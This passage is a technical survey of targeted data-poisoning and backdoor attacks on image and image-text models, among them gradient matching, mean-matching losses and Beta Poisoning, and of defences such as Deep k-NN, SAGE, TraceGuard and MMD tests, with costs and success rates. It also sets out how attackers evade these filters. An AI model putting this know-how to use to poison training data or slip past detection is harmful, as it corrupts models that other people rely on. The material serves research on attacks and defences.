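When poisons made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and the victim trained from scratch, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Its poisons had a slight colour shift in addition to the usual pixel budget of 8/255. Feature Collision poisons never succeeded in this setting. When the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained network instead, MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. The poisons' features neither matched the target's nor lay among those of the target's class, so an attack can succeed without placing poisons close to the target in feature space.

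Even a look-ahead loss is an imperfect measure of how effective the poisons are. In one test, the average loss on the surrogates stopped falling after about 25 updates, but the poisons kept getting more effective against newly trained victims for up to 200 updates.

Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, fewer than the 12,000 reported for Feature Collision. Their count excludes the clean images processed alongside the poisons, which number 99 per poison when 1% of the images are poisoned. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) include these images and estimate that the attack takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, whereas Huang and colleagues trained their victim models for 200 epochs. With a small network, crafting 500 poisons still took only about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

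### Witches' Brew: matching gradients

If an attacker could add the target frog to the training data with the label "ship", training would soon teach the model that answer. Each step would follow the gradient $g_t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t, y_{adv}; \theta)$. Geiping and colleagues instead alter ships so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction:

$$
\mathcal{B}(P) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_P\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}, \qquad g_P = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta).
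$$

The weights $\theta$ come from one network trained on clean data and stay fixed. Since $g_P$ is already a derivative with respect to the weights, the attacker has to differentiate it again with respect to the pixels.

A small training step of size $\alpha$ along a gradient $g$ changes the target's loss by about $-\alpha\langle g_t, g\rangle$. The loss therefore falls whenever the angle $\gamma$ between the two gradients is below 90 degrees. For larger steps, it is enough that

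$$
\alpha \Lambda < \cos\gamma\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g\|},
$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how fast $g_t$ changes with the weights. Geiping and colleagues prove a result of this kind, although the ratio of gradients is upside down in their statement of it and the right way up in their proof.

The condition must hold throughout the victim's training, but the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of weights. In a test run, the average alignment stayed positive in every epoch when the data contained poisons, but became negative after an early phase when it did not. This supports the method but does not guarantee that the alignment will hold for other networks.

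#### A mean-matching loss on gradients

Gradient matching is closer to distribution matching than its name suggests. Replacing the angle with a squared distance between average gradients gives

$$
\left\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\theta) - \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(t_j, y_{adv};\theta)\right\|^2,
$$

which is a squared MMD with a linear kernel, computed on each sample's gradient instead of its features. Bullseye Polytope compares averages too, so the main difference lies in what the attacker averages. A gradient reflects every layer of the network, and it also depends on the label.

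In the last layer, the gradient depends on the label as well as the features. If the model gives an image $x$ with the label "ship" a probability $q$ of being a ship, the gradient for the weights of the "ship" output is $-(1-q)\,\varphi(x)$. A clean ship with $q = 0.99$ contributes only 0.01 times its features, while a frog labelled "ship" with $q = 0.01$ contributes 0.99 times its features. Gradient matching therefore gives more weight to samples whose labels the model considers improbable. A poison with the same features as the mislabelled frog has the same last-layer gradient, so a perfect Feature Collision is also a perfect gradient match in that layer. Matching only the mean features doesn't generally match the gradient.

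#### Cost and results

Witches' Brew runs the poisons, but not the clean data, through the network. Geiping and colleagues use 250 steps and restart the optimisation eight times, for a total of 2,000 passes per poison. For 500 poisons, this equals 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, or about 40 if the second differentiation doubles the compute per pass. On ImageNet, crafting took less than four GPU-hours, whereas they estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch when poisons made up 0.05% of ImageNet and the pixel budget was 8/255.

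The attack's success depends on how the victim processes training images. Many developers randomly crop and flip them. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of poisons crafted on unmodified images from 100% to 32.5%. Applying random crops and flips during crafting raised it to 91%.

### What one update costs

The table counts forward and backward passes for one update of the poisons on one surrogate. It assumes $m = 50$ poisons, $n = 500$ references, $d = 512$ features, a network with $p$ weights and a training set of $N = 50{,}000$ images. The last row follows Geiping and colleagues' count for MetaPoison.

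| Loss | Passes | In this example | Other operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | $m$ | 50 | $md$ |
| Linear MMD | $m$ | 50 | $md$ |
| Gaussian MMD | $m$ | 50 | $m(n + m/2)d$ |
| Gradient matching | about $2m$ | 100 | $p$ |
| Two unrolled steps | about $6N$ | 300,000 | $2p$ |

The first three losses need the same number of passes because the attacker can compute the reference features once and store them. The Gaussian kernel also requires 25,000 comparisons between poisons and references and 1,225 between pairs of poisons. Computing these values and their gradients takes roughly 80 million arithmetic operations. A ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10 needs about a billion operations for one forward pass on one image, so the kernel adds less than 0.1% to the roughly 100 billion needed for forward and backward passes on 50 images.

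With this network, the kernel would take as much compute as the passes only at about 700,000 references. Matching an early layer as well would lower that number to about 6,000, because the first layers of this ResNet-18 output 65,536 values per image.

Random cosine features, which approximate a Gaussian kernel, are worthwhile only when references greatly outnumber random features and the network is small, or when the attacker works directly on pixels. Their computing time grows with the number of random features instead of the number of references. With 500 references, 2,000 random features would take about four times as long as the exact kernel.

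Sampling a minibatch of references at each update is more often useful. Bullseye Polytope applies dropout to its surrogates, which changes the reference features at every draw, so the attacker can't compute them once and reuse them. With 500 references, every update would require 500 extra forward passes. A random minibatch avoids most of these passes and still gives the correct gradient on average, because the terms that pull poisons towards the references are averages over them.

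Sampling the poisons is riskier because it changes the loss. If each update uses a random $b$ of the $m$ poisons, the expected mean-matching loss is

$$
\|\bar z - \bar r\|^2 + \frac{m-b}{b(m-1)}\,V_Z,
$$

where $V_Z$ is the variance of the poisons' features. With $b = m$ the extra term disappears. With $b = 1$ and a single target, the loss becomes that of Feature Collision. For 500 poisons in batches of 128, the extra term is only 0.6% of the variance.

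The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the number of updates, surrogates and images per update, rather than on the distance formula. Measured times are consistent with this. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, one transfer-learning attack took 60–63 seconds with Feature Collision and 66–72 with Bullseye Polytope on two kinds of GPU. Convex Polytope is an exception because it spends most of its time searching for coefficients. In the Bayesian attacks, sampling from the posterior takes the most computation.

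### Beta Poisoning: a density in place of the bi-level problem

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the computation required by bi-level attacks made less demanding heuristics appealing. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) proposed one such heuristic, Beta Poisoning, for linear classifiers that work directly on pixels. It lowers overall accuracy instead of causing one target to be misclassified. It is not a clean-label attack, since a poison may look like a frog and carry the label "ship".

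Each poison $x$ maximises a density estimate computed from images $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of one class:

$$
q(x) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - r_j\|^2}{h}\right),
$$

where $h$ is the average distance between those images. The poison then carries the label of another class. Enough of these poisons make the classes overlap, so that no linear boundary can separate them.

Beta Poisoning thus minimises the attraction-only loss, which is MMD without the repulsion, one poison at a time. It uses the pixels themselves as features and sets the bandwidth so that $2\sigma^2 = h$. This bandwidth makes the similarity between two images depend on the units of the pixel values, because the exponent divides a squared distance by $h$, which is itself a distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and two images are the average distance apart, say 10, their similarity is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.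 On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be $e^{-2550}$, which rounds to zero. With the median heuristic, the similarity is about 0.61 on either scale.

Cinà and colleagues add some variety to the poisons by building each one as a weighted sum of a different random selection of images. This also saves time, because the attacker optimises about 30 weights instead of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

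Beta Poisoning took 9 seconds to craft 75 poisons against a logistic regression that separates frogs from ships, while the bi-level attack took 1.8 to 4.7 hours, depending on regularisation. Against a support vector machine, another linear classifier, Beta Poisoning took 7 seconds and the bi-level attack took 40 to 116 seconds. Beta Poisoning reduced accuracy by a comparable amount, and sometimes by more when regularisation was weak. However, the poisons made up 20% of the training data, far more than in the attacks on deep networks.

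Cinà and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that changes the labels of randomly chosen images. Those images are an ordinary sample of their original class, so their MMD from that class is close to zero. They argue that relabelled images in sparse regions may do little harm, which is why their own attack seeks dense ones. If so, matching the whole distribution would be the wrong aim and their attack's lack of repulsion would be an advantage, but they did not test a full MMD loss.

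### Changing only the loss

Published attacks usually differ in their surrogates, image processing and pixel budgets as well as their losses, which makes the effect of the loss hard to isolate. Geiping and colleagues removed much of this problem by keeping their own procedure, with a single surrogate, and changing only the loss. They trained the victim models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. Each success rate covers ten targets, with eight victims per target. They also ran the complete MetaPoison method.

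| Victim (pixel budget) | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Feature Collision | MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network (32/255) | 86.3% | 78.8% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18 (16/255) | 90.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 42.5% |

On the six-layer network, gradient matching and mean matching did about equally well, given standard errors of 8 to 9 points. On the ResNet-18, mean matching almost never worked. Depth may explain the change, but the pixel budget was also twice as large for the six-layer network. The first row of the table gives MetaPoison's result at 16/255 instead, because it did better at that budget.

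Gradient matching beat MetaPoison in both rows, even though MetaPoison approximates the bi-level problem much more directly. A loss that approximates this problem more closely therefore does not necessarily produce a more effective attack, at least when an optimiser has to minimise it in a realistic number of steps.

### The 2020 benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier success rates were not comparable. When they reproduced the original set-ups, Feature Collision succeeded in 92% of trials and Convex Polytope in 88%. Random crops and flips during the victim's training lowered these rates to 51% and 19%. When they mirrored the target image, Feature Collision succeeded in only 7% of trials.

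The benchmark tests every attack on the same randomly chosen targets with the same pixel budget. For transfer learning on CIFAR-10, the feature extractor is trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The victim then trains a linear classifier on 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisons. When the victim trains from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 images are poisons. The table gives the success rates.

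| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractors | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | 32% |

When the attacker knew the extractor, mean matching succeeded far more often than the other two feature losses. When the extractor was unknown, all three succeeded at most 10% of the time, so the choice of loss hardly mattered. These attackers had only one surrogate, whereas the earlier Bullseye Polytope experiments used up to 18.

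Gradient matching also benefits from more surrogates. In the CIFAR-10 from-scratch test, Geiping and colleagues reached an average success rate of 30% with one ResNet-18 surrogate, but only 8% against VGG11 victims. With six surrogates, two of each victim architecture, the average rose to 41% and the VGG11 result to 35%.

On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and Witches' Brew in 8 (32%), reversing their order on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the 12-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 14 points. However, Bullseye Polytope's rise from 2% on CIFAR-10 to 44% is too large to be due to chance.

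A newer comparison in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, in a version dated September 2026, also found that gradient matching succeeded more often than Bullseye Polytope. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-13 network, gradient matching succeeded in an average of 68% of trials across six groups of targets, compared with 23% for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet with VGG-16, also across six groups, the averages were 67% and 62%. All the published TinyImageNet rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each group had only four targets, with eight trials each.

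It is unclear why mean matching does so much better on TinyImageNet. A larger share of poisons relative to the target's class can't explain the newer result, because the ratio is the same on both datasets (50 poisons to 500 clean images on TinyImageNet, and 500 to 5,000 on CIFAR-10). Networks classify TinyImageNet less reliably, so targets may lie closer to a decision boundary, but neither study isolates this factor.

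### Objects seen from new angles

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, found that Witches' Brew poisons crafted for one view of a car rarely worked on other views. They gave the attacker ten photographs from different angles, matched their average gradient, and tested the model on the remaining views.

They also changed the loss. The angle between two gradients ignores their size, but a larger gradient moves the victim's weights further. Correctly labelled poisons usually have small gradients, as the last-layer example shows, and clean images may outweigh them. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the two measures:

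$$
D = \|g_P - g_T\|^2\,\big(1 - \cos(g_P, g_T)\big),
$$

where $g_P$ and $g_T$ are here the average gradients of the poisons and of the known views. The squared distance is the linear MMD of the gradients, so the table compares this loss with and without information about the angle. The victims trained from scratch, with poisons making up 1% of CIFAR-10 or 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

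| Victim and data | Angle only | Squared distance only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 30.4% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 48.4% | 16.5% | 56.2% |

The product did best in every row, and on CIFAR-10 it beat the angle alone by an average of 19.5 points. The squared distance did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet. On the single-target benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the squared distance reached 19%, the angle 30%, and the product 38%, or 46% with four surrogates.

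Chen and colleagues then photographed five everyday objects, including a cup and a keyboard, in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. With 20 known photographs of each object, the attack succeeded on 55% of the remaining photographs. They did not run Bullseye Polytope on the cars or these objects. Bullseye Polytope's multi-view results come from transfer learning, so those results do not show whether matching features or gradients generalises better to new views.

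Another experiment retrained the surrogate on the current poisons during crafting, which brings gradient matching closer to a bi-level attack. More retraining helped with the cars but required proportionally more computation. In the single-target benchmark, it lowered the success rate from 38% to 24%, and Chen and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Easy and hard targets

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses only clean training to predict how hard a target is to poison. The researchers trained 100 clean CIFAR-10 models for 40 epochs each and measured how often they classified the target correctly across all epochs and runs. A target that the models nearly always classify correctly should be hard to poison.

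They then attacked the 50 highest-scoring (hard) and 50 lowest-scoring (easy) targets in each class. For aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded in 47% of trials on hard targets and 94% on easy ones. In transfer learning with a known extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of hard targets and 95% of easy ones, while Feature Collision succeeded on 1% and 28%. Mean matching thus still outperformed the pairwise loss in both groups.

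Gradient matching needed far more poisons for hard targets than for easy ones. In a test with ten targets of each kind, it reached 70% success on the easy targets when poisons made up 0.1% of the training data. On the hard targets, it reached 64% success with 1% poisons and only 73% with 5%, fifty times the share that gave a similar result on the easy targets.

The score is less useful for ordinary targets than these extremes suggest. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, it did not predict difficulty consistently for either attack.

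## Detection tests and the trade-off between hiding and effect

Most of the success rates so far are for a victim that trains on every sample supplied. A defender can filter the data first. Matching a target makes poisons easier to filter out, because a poison labelled "ship" with the features of a frog has mostly frogs as its nearest neighbours.

### Deep k-NN and centroid filtering

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed Deep k-NN, which removes a sample if its label differs from the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the feature space of the last hidden layer.

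The choice of $k$ depends on how many poisons there are. With $m$ poisons, each has at most $m-1$ others as neighbours. If the remaining neighbours are all frogs, they outvote the poisons once

$$
k - (m-1) > m-1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k > 2(m-1).
$$

The defender does not know $m$, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of one to two times the number of samples per class. A much larger $k$ removes too many clean images, because the neighbourhood of a clean frog image then extends into other classes.

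A centroid filter removes a fixed share of each class, starting with the samples farthest from the class mean. Against Convex Polytope, it removed 509 of 510 poisons and 9.1% of the clean images, while Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Against Feature Collision, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisons, but the centroid filter removed only 395. These tests included only poisons that had succeeded without a defence.

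#### Five, ten and 25 poisons

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both filters against Bullseye Polytope in linear transfer learning, with 500 training images and an attacker who did not expect a filter. Without a filter, the attack succeeded in 42.5% of trials with five poisons and 57.75% with ten.

| Filter | Poisons | Images removed | Poisons among them | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
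| Deep k-NN, $k=1$ | 5 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 20.5% |
| Deep k-NN, $k=10$ | 5 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Deep k-NN, $k=10$ | 10 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| Deep k-NN, $k=22$ | 10 | 31.2 | 9.9 | 0.25% |
| Centroid, 10% per class | 5 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.25% |
| Centroid, 10% per class | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 37.5% |
| Centroid, 20% per class | 10 | 100 | 9.9 | 0.25% |

The Deep k-NN results fit the voting rule, which requires $k$ to exceed 8 for five poisons and 18 for ten. Convex Polytope's poisons were easier to remove than Bullseye Polytope's. With ten poisons and $k=6$, the filter caught an average of 8.5 for Convex Polytope and 4.8 for Bullseye Polytope. This suggests that Bullseye poisons are often one another's nearest neighbours, which helps them pass the vote, while Convex Polytope's are more scattered.

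The centroid filter ranked the poisons almost perfectly. When it removed nine ships from a class with ten poisons, nearly all were poisons. But it must also remove the same share of images from the other nine classes, which contain no poisons.

With 25 poisons, the centroid filter failed, as removing 40% of the data lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. Half of the ships were poisons, which shifted the class mean. If poisons make up a share $\rho$ of a class and lie a distance $D$ from its clean mean, the overall mean moves by $\rho D$ towards them. The poisons are then $(1-\rho)D$ from the overall mean, and the clean mean is $\rho D$ from it. At $\rho = 0.5$ these distances are equal, so distance from the overall mean no longer distinguishes the poisons from the clean ships. Deep k-NN still found all 25 poisons once $k$ reached about twice their number.

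Deep k-NN is weak when the target's class has too few clean images to outvote the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons went undetected when they outnumbered the training images of the target's class. Peri and colleagues had proposed duplicating the images of small classes before filtering, which kept their defence effective against five poisons however small the target's class was.

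Duplication cannot help if the target belongs to no class in the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets and tried to get them classified as ships. With $k=50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Only a $k$ above 150 stopped it completely, and that also removed 45 clean images.

### Defences against Beta Poisoning

Because Beta Poisoning has no repulsion, its poisons crowd together near the mean of the class they imitate. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* proposes four filters that exploit this pattern. For poisons that look like frogs and carry the label "ship", they work as follows:

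- The proximity filter flags samples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- The neighbourhood filter flags samples for which the nearest 10% of the data has a different majority label from the nearest 20%. A poison's closest neighbours are other poisons, and real frogs surround them.
- The clustering filter measures how far each "ship" is from the mean of the frogs, groups these distances and flags the group with the smallest.
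- The threshold filter uses the same distances but flags every "ship" below a fixed cut-off.

The experiments separated two classes at a time, with a poisoning rate of 20%. The proximity and threshold filters made no errors on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The clustering filter was 99.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. The neighbourhood filter found 98% of the CIFAR-10 poisons, but 38% of the samples it flagged were clean.

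These figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings that maximised accuracy, which requires knowing which samples are poisons. Using the last two filters also requires knowing which class the attacker is imitating.

A full MMD loss would probably defeat the proximity filter, because its repulsion would make the poisons as spread out as ordinary frogs. But their labels would still differ from those of the frogs around them, and spreading them out would leave more real frogs between them to outvote them in Deep k-NN. No one appears to have tested this variant of the attack.

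### SAGE: using a few known poisons

Han and colleagues assume that an investigator has already confirmed a few poisons, for example after an incident. By default, their defence, SAGE, needs only 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: two poisons and two clean images from each of the ten classes.

SAGE compares every other training image with these 22. It uses a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, so the attacker's data has no influence on the features. The extractor learns to place images of the same class close together, as measured by cosine similarity $s$. For a candidate $x$, the estimated probability of being a poison is

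$$
\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s(x, x_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s(x, x_j)}},
$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest images count. SAGE removes the candidate if this value is at least 0.5. Suppose the candidate is equally similar to both poisons and equally similar to all 20 clean images. With $\tau = 13$, about the value that training produced in one set of experiments, the similarity to the poisons must then be higher by $\ln(10)/13$, or about 0.18.

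This rule does not use the target or neighbours' labels, so SAGE can also detect gradient-matching poisons, which need not lie near the target. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and a pixel budget of 16/255. Each entry shows the attack's success rate over 20 trials, then the number of images removed, with the number of poisons among them in brackets. The EPIC defence drops samples whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

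| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 25% | 0%, 769 (497) | 10%, 273 (85) | 0%, 9,190 (454) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0%, 832 (496) | 0%, 363 (176) | 15%, 9,237 (481) |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5%, 897 (480) | 10%, 225 (39) | 5%, 20,174 (60) |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons while removing less than 2% of the data. Deep k-NN missed most of them, in contrast to its earlier results. A tight pixel budget may be the reason, because a poison that cannot move far stays among images with its own label. Deep k-NN removed 65 Bullseye poisons at a budget of 8/255, 176 at 16/255 and 219 at 22/255.

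The success rates are harder to interpret than the counts. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. In the same test, accuracy on clean images fell from about 95% to between 88% and 91% under every defence, including SAGE, which removed too few images to explain such a loss. The retrained models may therefore have differed from the undefended ones in some other way that also weakened the attack. Han and colleagues do not report a control with images removed at random.

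On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the Bullseye poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, or from six successful trials to two. Four clean-label backdoors were also harder to stop, and SAGE lowered their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%.

SAGE's results also depend on which verified images are used. When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random instead of balancing them across classes, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

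SAGE relies on poisons resembling one another. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make them more diverse, which would make each poison somewhat less effective, but they did not test this. The choice of loss would affect how easy this is. With a single target, a Gaussian MMD pulls all the poisons to one point, whereas mean matching lets them differ as long as their average matches the target.

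### TraceGuard: images paired with text

Many newer models learn from images paired with text, which has no fixed set of labels to compare. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of disagreeing neighbours to such data. They argue that a filter should look for whatever makes an attack work. A small set of poisons has to push the model repeatedly in the same direction, so the poisons are likely to share phrases or associations even when each pair looks normal.

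TraceGuard uses frozen image and text encoders, and so needs no access to the victim's model. One of its measures takes the ten images $N(i)$ most similar to image $i$ and averages the similarity between their texts and text $y_i$:

$$
S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \langle e(y_i),\, e(y_j) \rangle,
$$

where $e$ is the text encoder. A low value means that similar images come with different texts, much like a ship surrounded by frogs. A second measure does the same with images and texts exchanged. The other four measure:

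- whether going from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same samples as going in the opposite order
- how much the similarity to neighbours drops between images and texts
- how common the sample's most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset
- how much $S(i)$ rises when one phrase is deleted.

TraceGuard combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each sample in the top 10%. It then picks one ranking and treats its top share $p$ as suspicious, choosing the $p$ that maximises $p(c-2)$, where $c$ is the average count inside that share minus the average outside. For example, a top 5% with $c = 4$ would score 0.10 and a top 10% with $c = 3.5$ would score 0.15, so TraceGuard would choose the larger group. Finally, it may redraw the group based on uncommon phrases that many of the suspicious samples share, or on a sharp drop in one measure.

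Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean samples. VDC, the competing filter that found the largest share of poisons, removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean samples. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack's success measure was at most 1% after training on data filtered by TraceGuard, although one of these attacks had reached only 0.02% without any defence.

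A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisons, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate test, removing every poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

TraceGuard also works poorly when poisons are rare or absent. It missed BadCLIP++ poisons at all four poisoning rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested. It also removed 5–10% of the samples from datasets without poisons, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources.

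### Can MMD serve the defender?

A defender with a trusted set of clean images could also compute the MMD between that set and the training data. The defender can check whether the value is suspicious with a permutation test, which pools the two sets, splits them at random many times and computes the MMD of each split. If the real value exceeds 95% of the random ones, the test detects a difference. When both sets come from the same distribution, it gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

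The evidence on such tests comes from adversarial inputs, which attackers alter to fool a trained model, rather than from poisoned training data. In an early study from 2017, Carlini and Wagner reported that an MMD test usually failed to tell adversarial images from natural ones.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this result on CIFAR-10 and traced it to how earlier researchers had applied the test. Those researchers had used a Gaussian kernel on pixels, which measures image similarity poorly, and had not tuned its bandwidth. They had also assumed that adversarial images are independent, which is false if, for example, an attacker makes several from one photograph.

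The improved test compares features as well as pixels, with the kernel

$$
k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,\kappa(\varphi(x),\varphi(y)) + \epsilon_0\big]\, q(x,y),
$$

where $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on features near the end of a classifier, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on pixels and $\epsilon_0$ is a number between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues tuned $\epsilon_0$ and both bandwidths on part of the data to maximise the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, then tested on the rest. They also replaced the random splits with a procedure that allows for dependence. With sets of 500 images, this test detected all six attacks they tried more reliably than any of the alternatives. An attacker who tried to fool both the classifier and a version of the test with fixed settings fooled the classifier with only 61% of images, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and still did not evade the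 test.

Its power drops quickly in small or mixed sets. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that the same test detected 83% of batches of 50 adversarial images but only 29% of batches of ten. They argue that adversarial images often differ from clean ones in how widely their features spread, a difference to which MMD responds weakly in small samples. They therefore propose comparing the spread directly, with

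$$
V = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z)] - \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')],
$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the features of two independent images. For a Gaussian kernel, $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm for batches of 50 images when some of them were clean.

| Clean share of the batch | MMD test | Difference in spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 40% | 34% | 100% |
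| 60% | 20% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 5% | 78% |
| 100% (false alarms) | 4% | 6% |

The test of spread is easier to evade. When the attacker also minimised the difference in spread, the test detected only 61% of batches of 50 adversarial images. Combined with a test that measures how features respond to random noise, it still detected every batch.

#### What carries over to rare poisons

The effect of dilution applies to poisons too. If a share $\rho$ of the training data is poisoned, the mean embedding of the data is a weighted average of the clean and poisoned ones, so

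$$
\mathrm{MMD}(\text{training data},\ \text{clean}) = \rho\ \mathrm{MMD}(\text{poisons},\ \text{clean}).
$$

Suppose the squared MMD between poisons and clean images is 1, which is large for a Gaussian kernel. If 5 of 500 images are poisons, the squared MMD between the whole set and clean images is only 0.0001. Two clean sets of 500 would have an average squared MMD of about 0.0016 from sampling alone, if the average similarity between images is 0.6. The test corrects for this average, but random variation around it can easily hide a difference as small as 0.0001.

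Testing each class separately makes poisons easier to detect. Five poisons among fifty ships produce a difference of 0.01, which is less than the average of 0.016 that sampling alone produces between two sets of fifty. Five hundred poisons among 5,000 ships also produce a difference of 0.01, but the sampling average falls to 0.00016, so the difference should be easy to detect. In general, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with $m^2/n$ for $m$ poisons among $n$ images, so adding clean images without adding poisons makes the poisons harder to detect.

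These examples are optimistic, because clean-label poisons may differ much less from clean ships. An attacker can also reduce the difference by adding MMD to the training loss, as Xia and colleagues did. The defender needs reference images from the same source, since the test also responds to harmless differences. A positive result does not show which samples are poisoned. The witness function could rank samples by how over-represented their region is, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested it on poisoned training data.

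### Should poisons resemble clean data?

If defenders look for differences, an attacker seems to benefit from making poisons resemble clean data. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, treat resemblance as one of two competing goals. They train a generator to produce poisons, a discriminator to tell them from genuine data, and a classifier that represents the victim. In simplified form, the generator minimises

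$$
\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{resemble} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{damage},
$$

where the first loss is small when the discriminator cannot recognise the poisons and the second is large when the classifier does badly on them. At $\alpha = 1$ the generator only imitates genuine data, and at $\alpha = 0$ it ignores detection.

A toy version of the frog attack shows the trade-off. Suppose the clean ships are at 0, the frog is at 1, and the poison's position $a$ is chosen to minimise $\alpha a^2 + (1-\alpha)(1-a)^2$. The minimum is at $a = 1-\alpha$, so putting more weight $\alpha$ on resembling the ships moves the poison away from the frog.

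Two attacks from May 2026, Density-aware Sample-specific Attack and Checkerboard, instead push triggered samples away from clean data so that the model learns the trigger. A backdoor works only if the model learns to respond to its trigger, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues want to lower the model's accuracy and need no trigger.

Separation can help because samples that already fit their labels barely affect training, as the last-layer gradient showed. Training on a triggered ship with ordinary features therefore does little to make the model use the trigger, but if the ship's features are unusual, the model can reduce its loss by relying on the trigger.

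Part of the disagreement also depends on which clean data is being compared. A working backdoor can make frog images with the trigger resemble clean ship images, but not clean frog images. Xia and colleagues achieved this resemblance to the ship images by controlling training. When an attacker supplies only data, hiding the poison tends to weaken the attack, as it did with the correctly labelled poisons of Qi and colleagues.

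Li and colleagues measured the same trade-off against an attacker who knew how TraceGuard works. For BadCLIP++, the attacker adjusted the images and used four alternative phrasings of the text. TraceGuard then found only 1% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate without a defence also dropped, from 87% to 8%. The trade-off favoured the defender less for another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor. Two alternative phrasings reduced the share of poisons found from 100% to 13%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.
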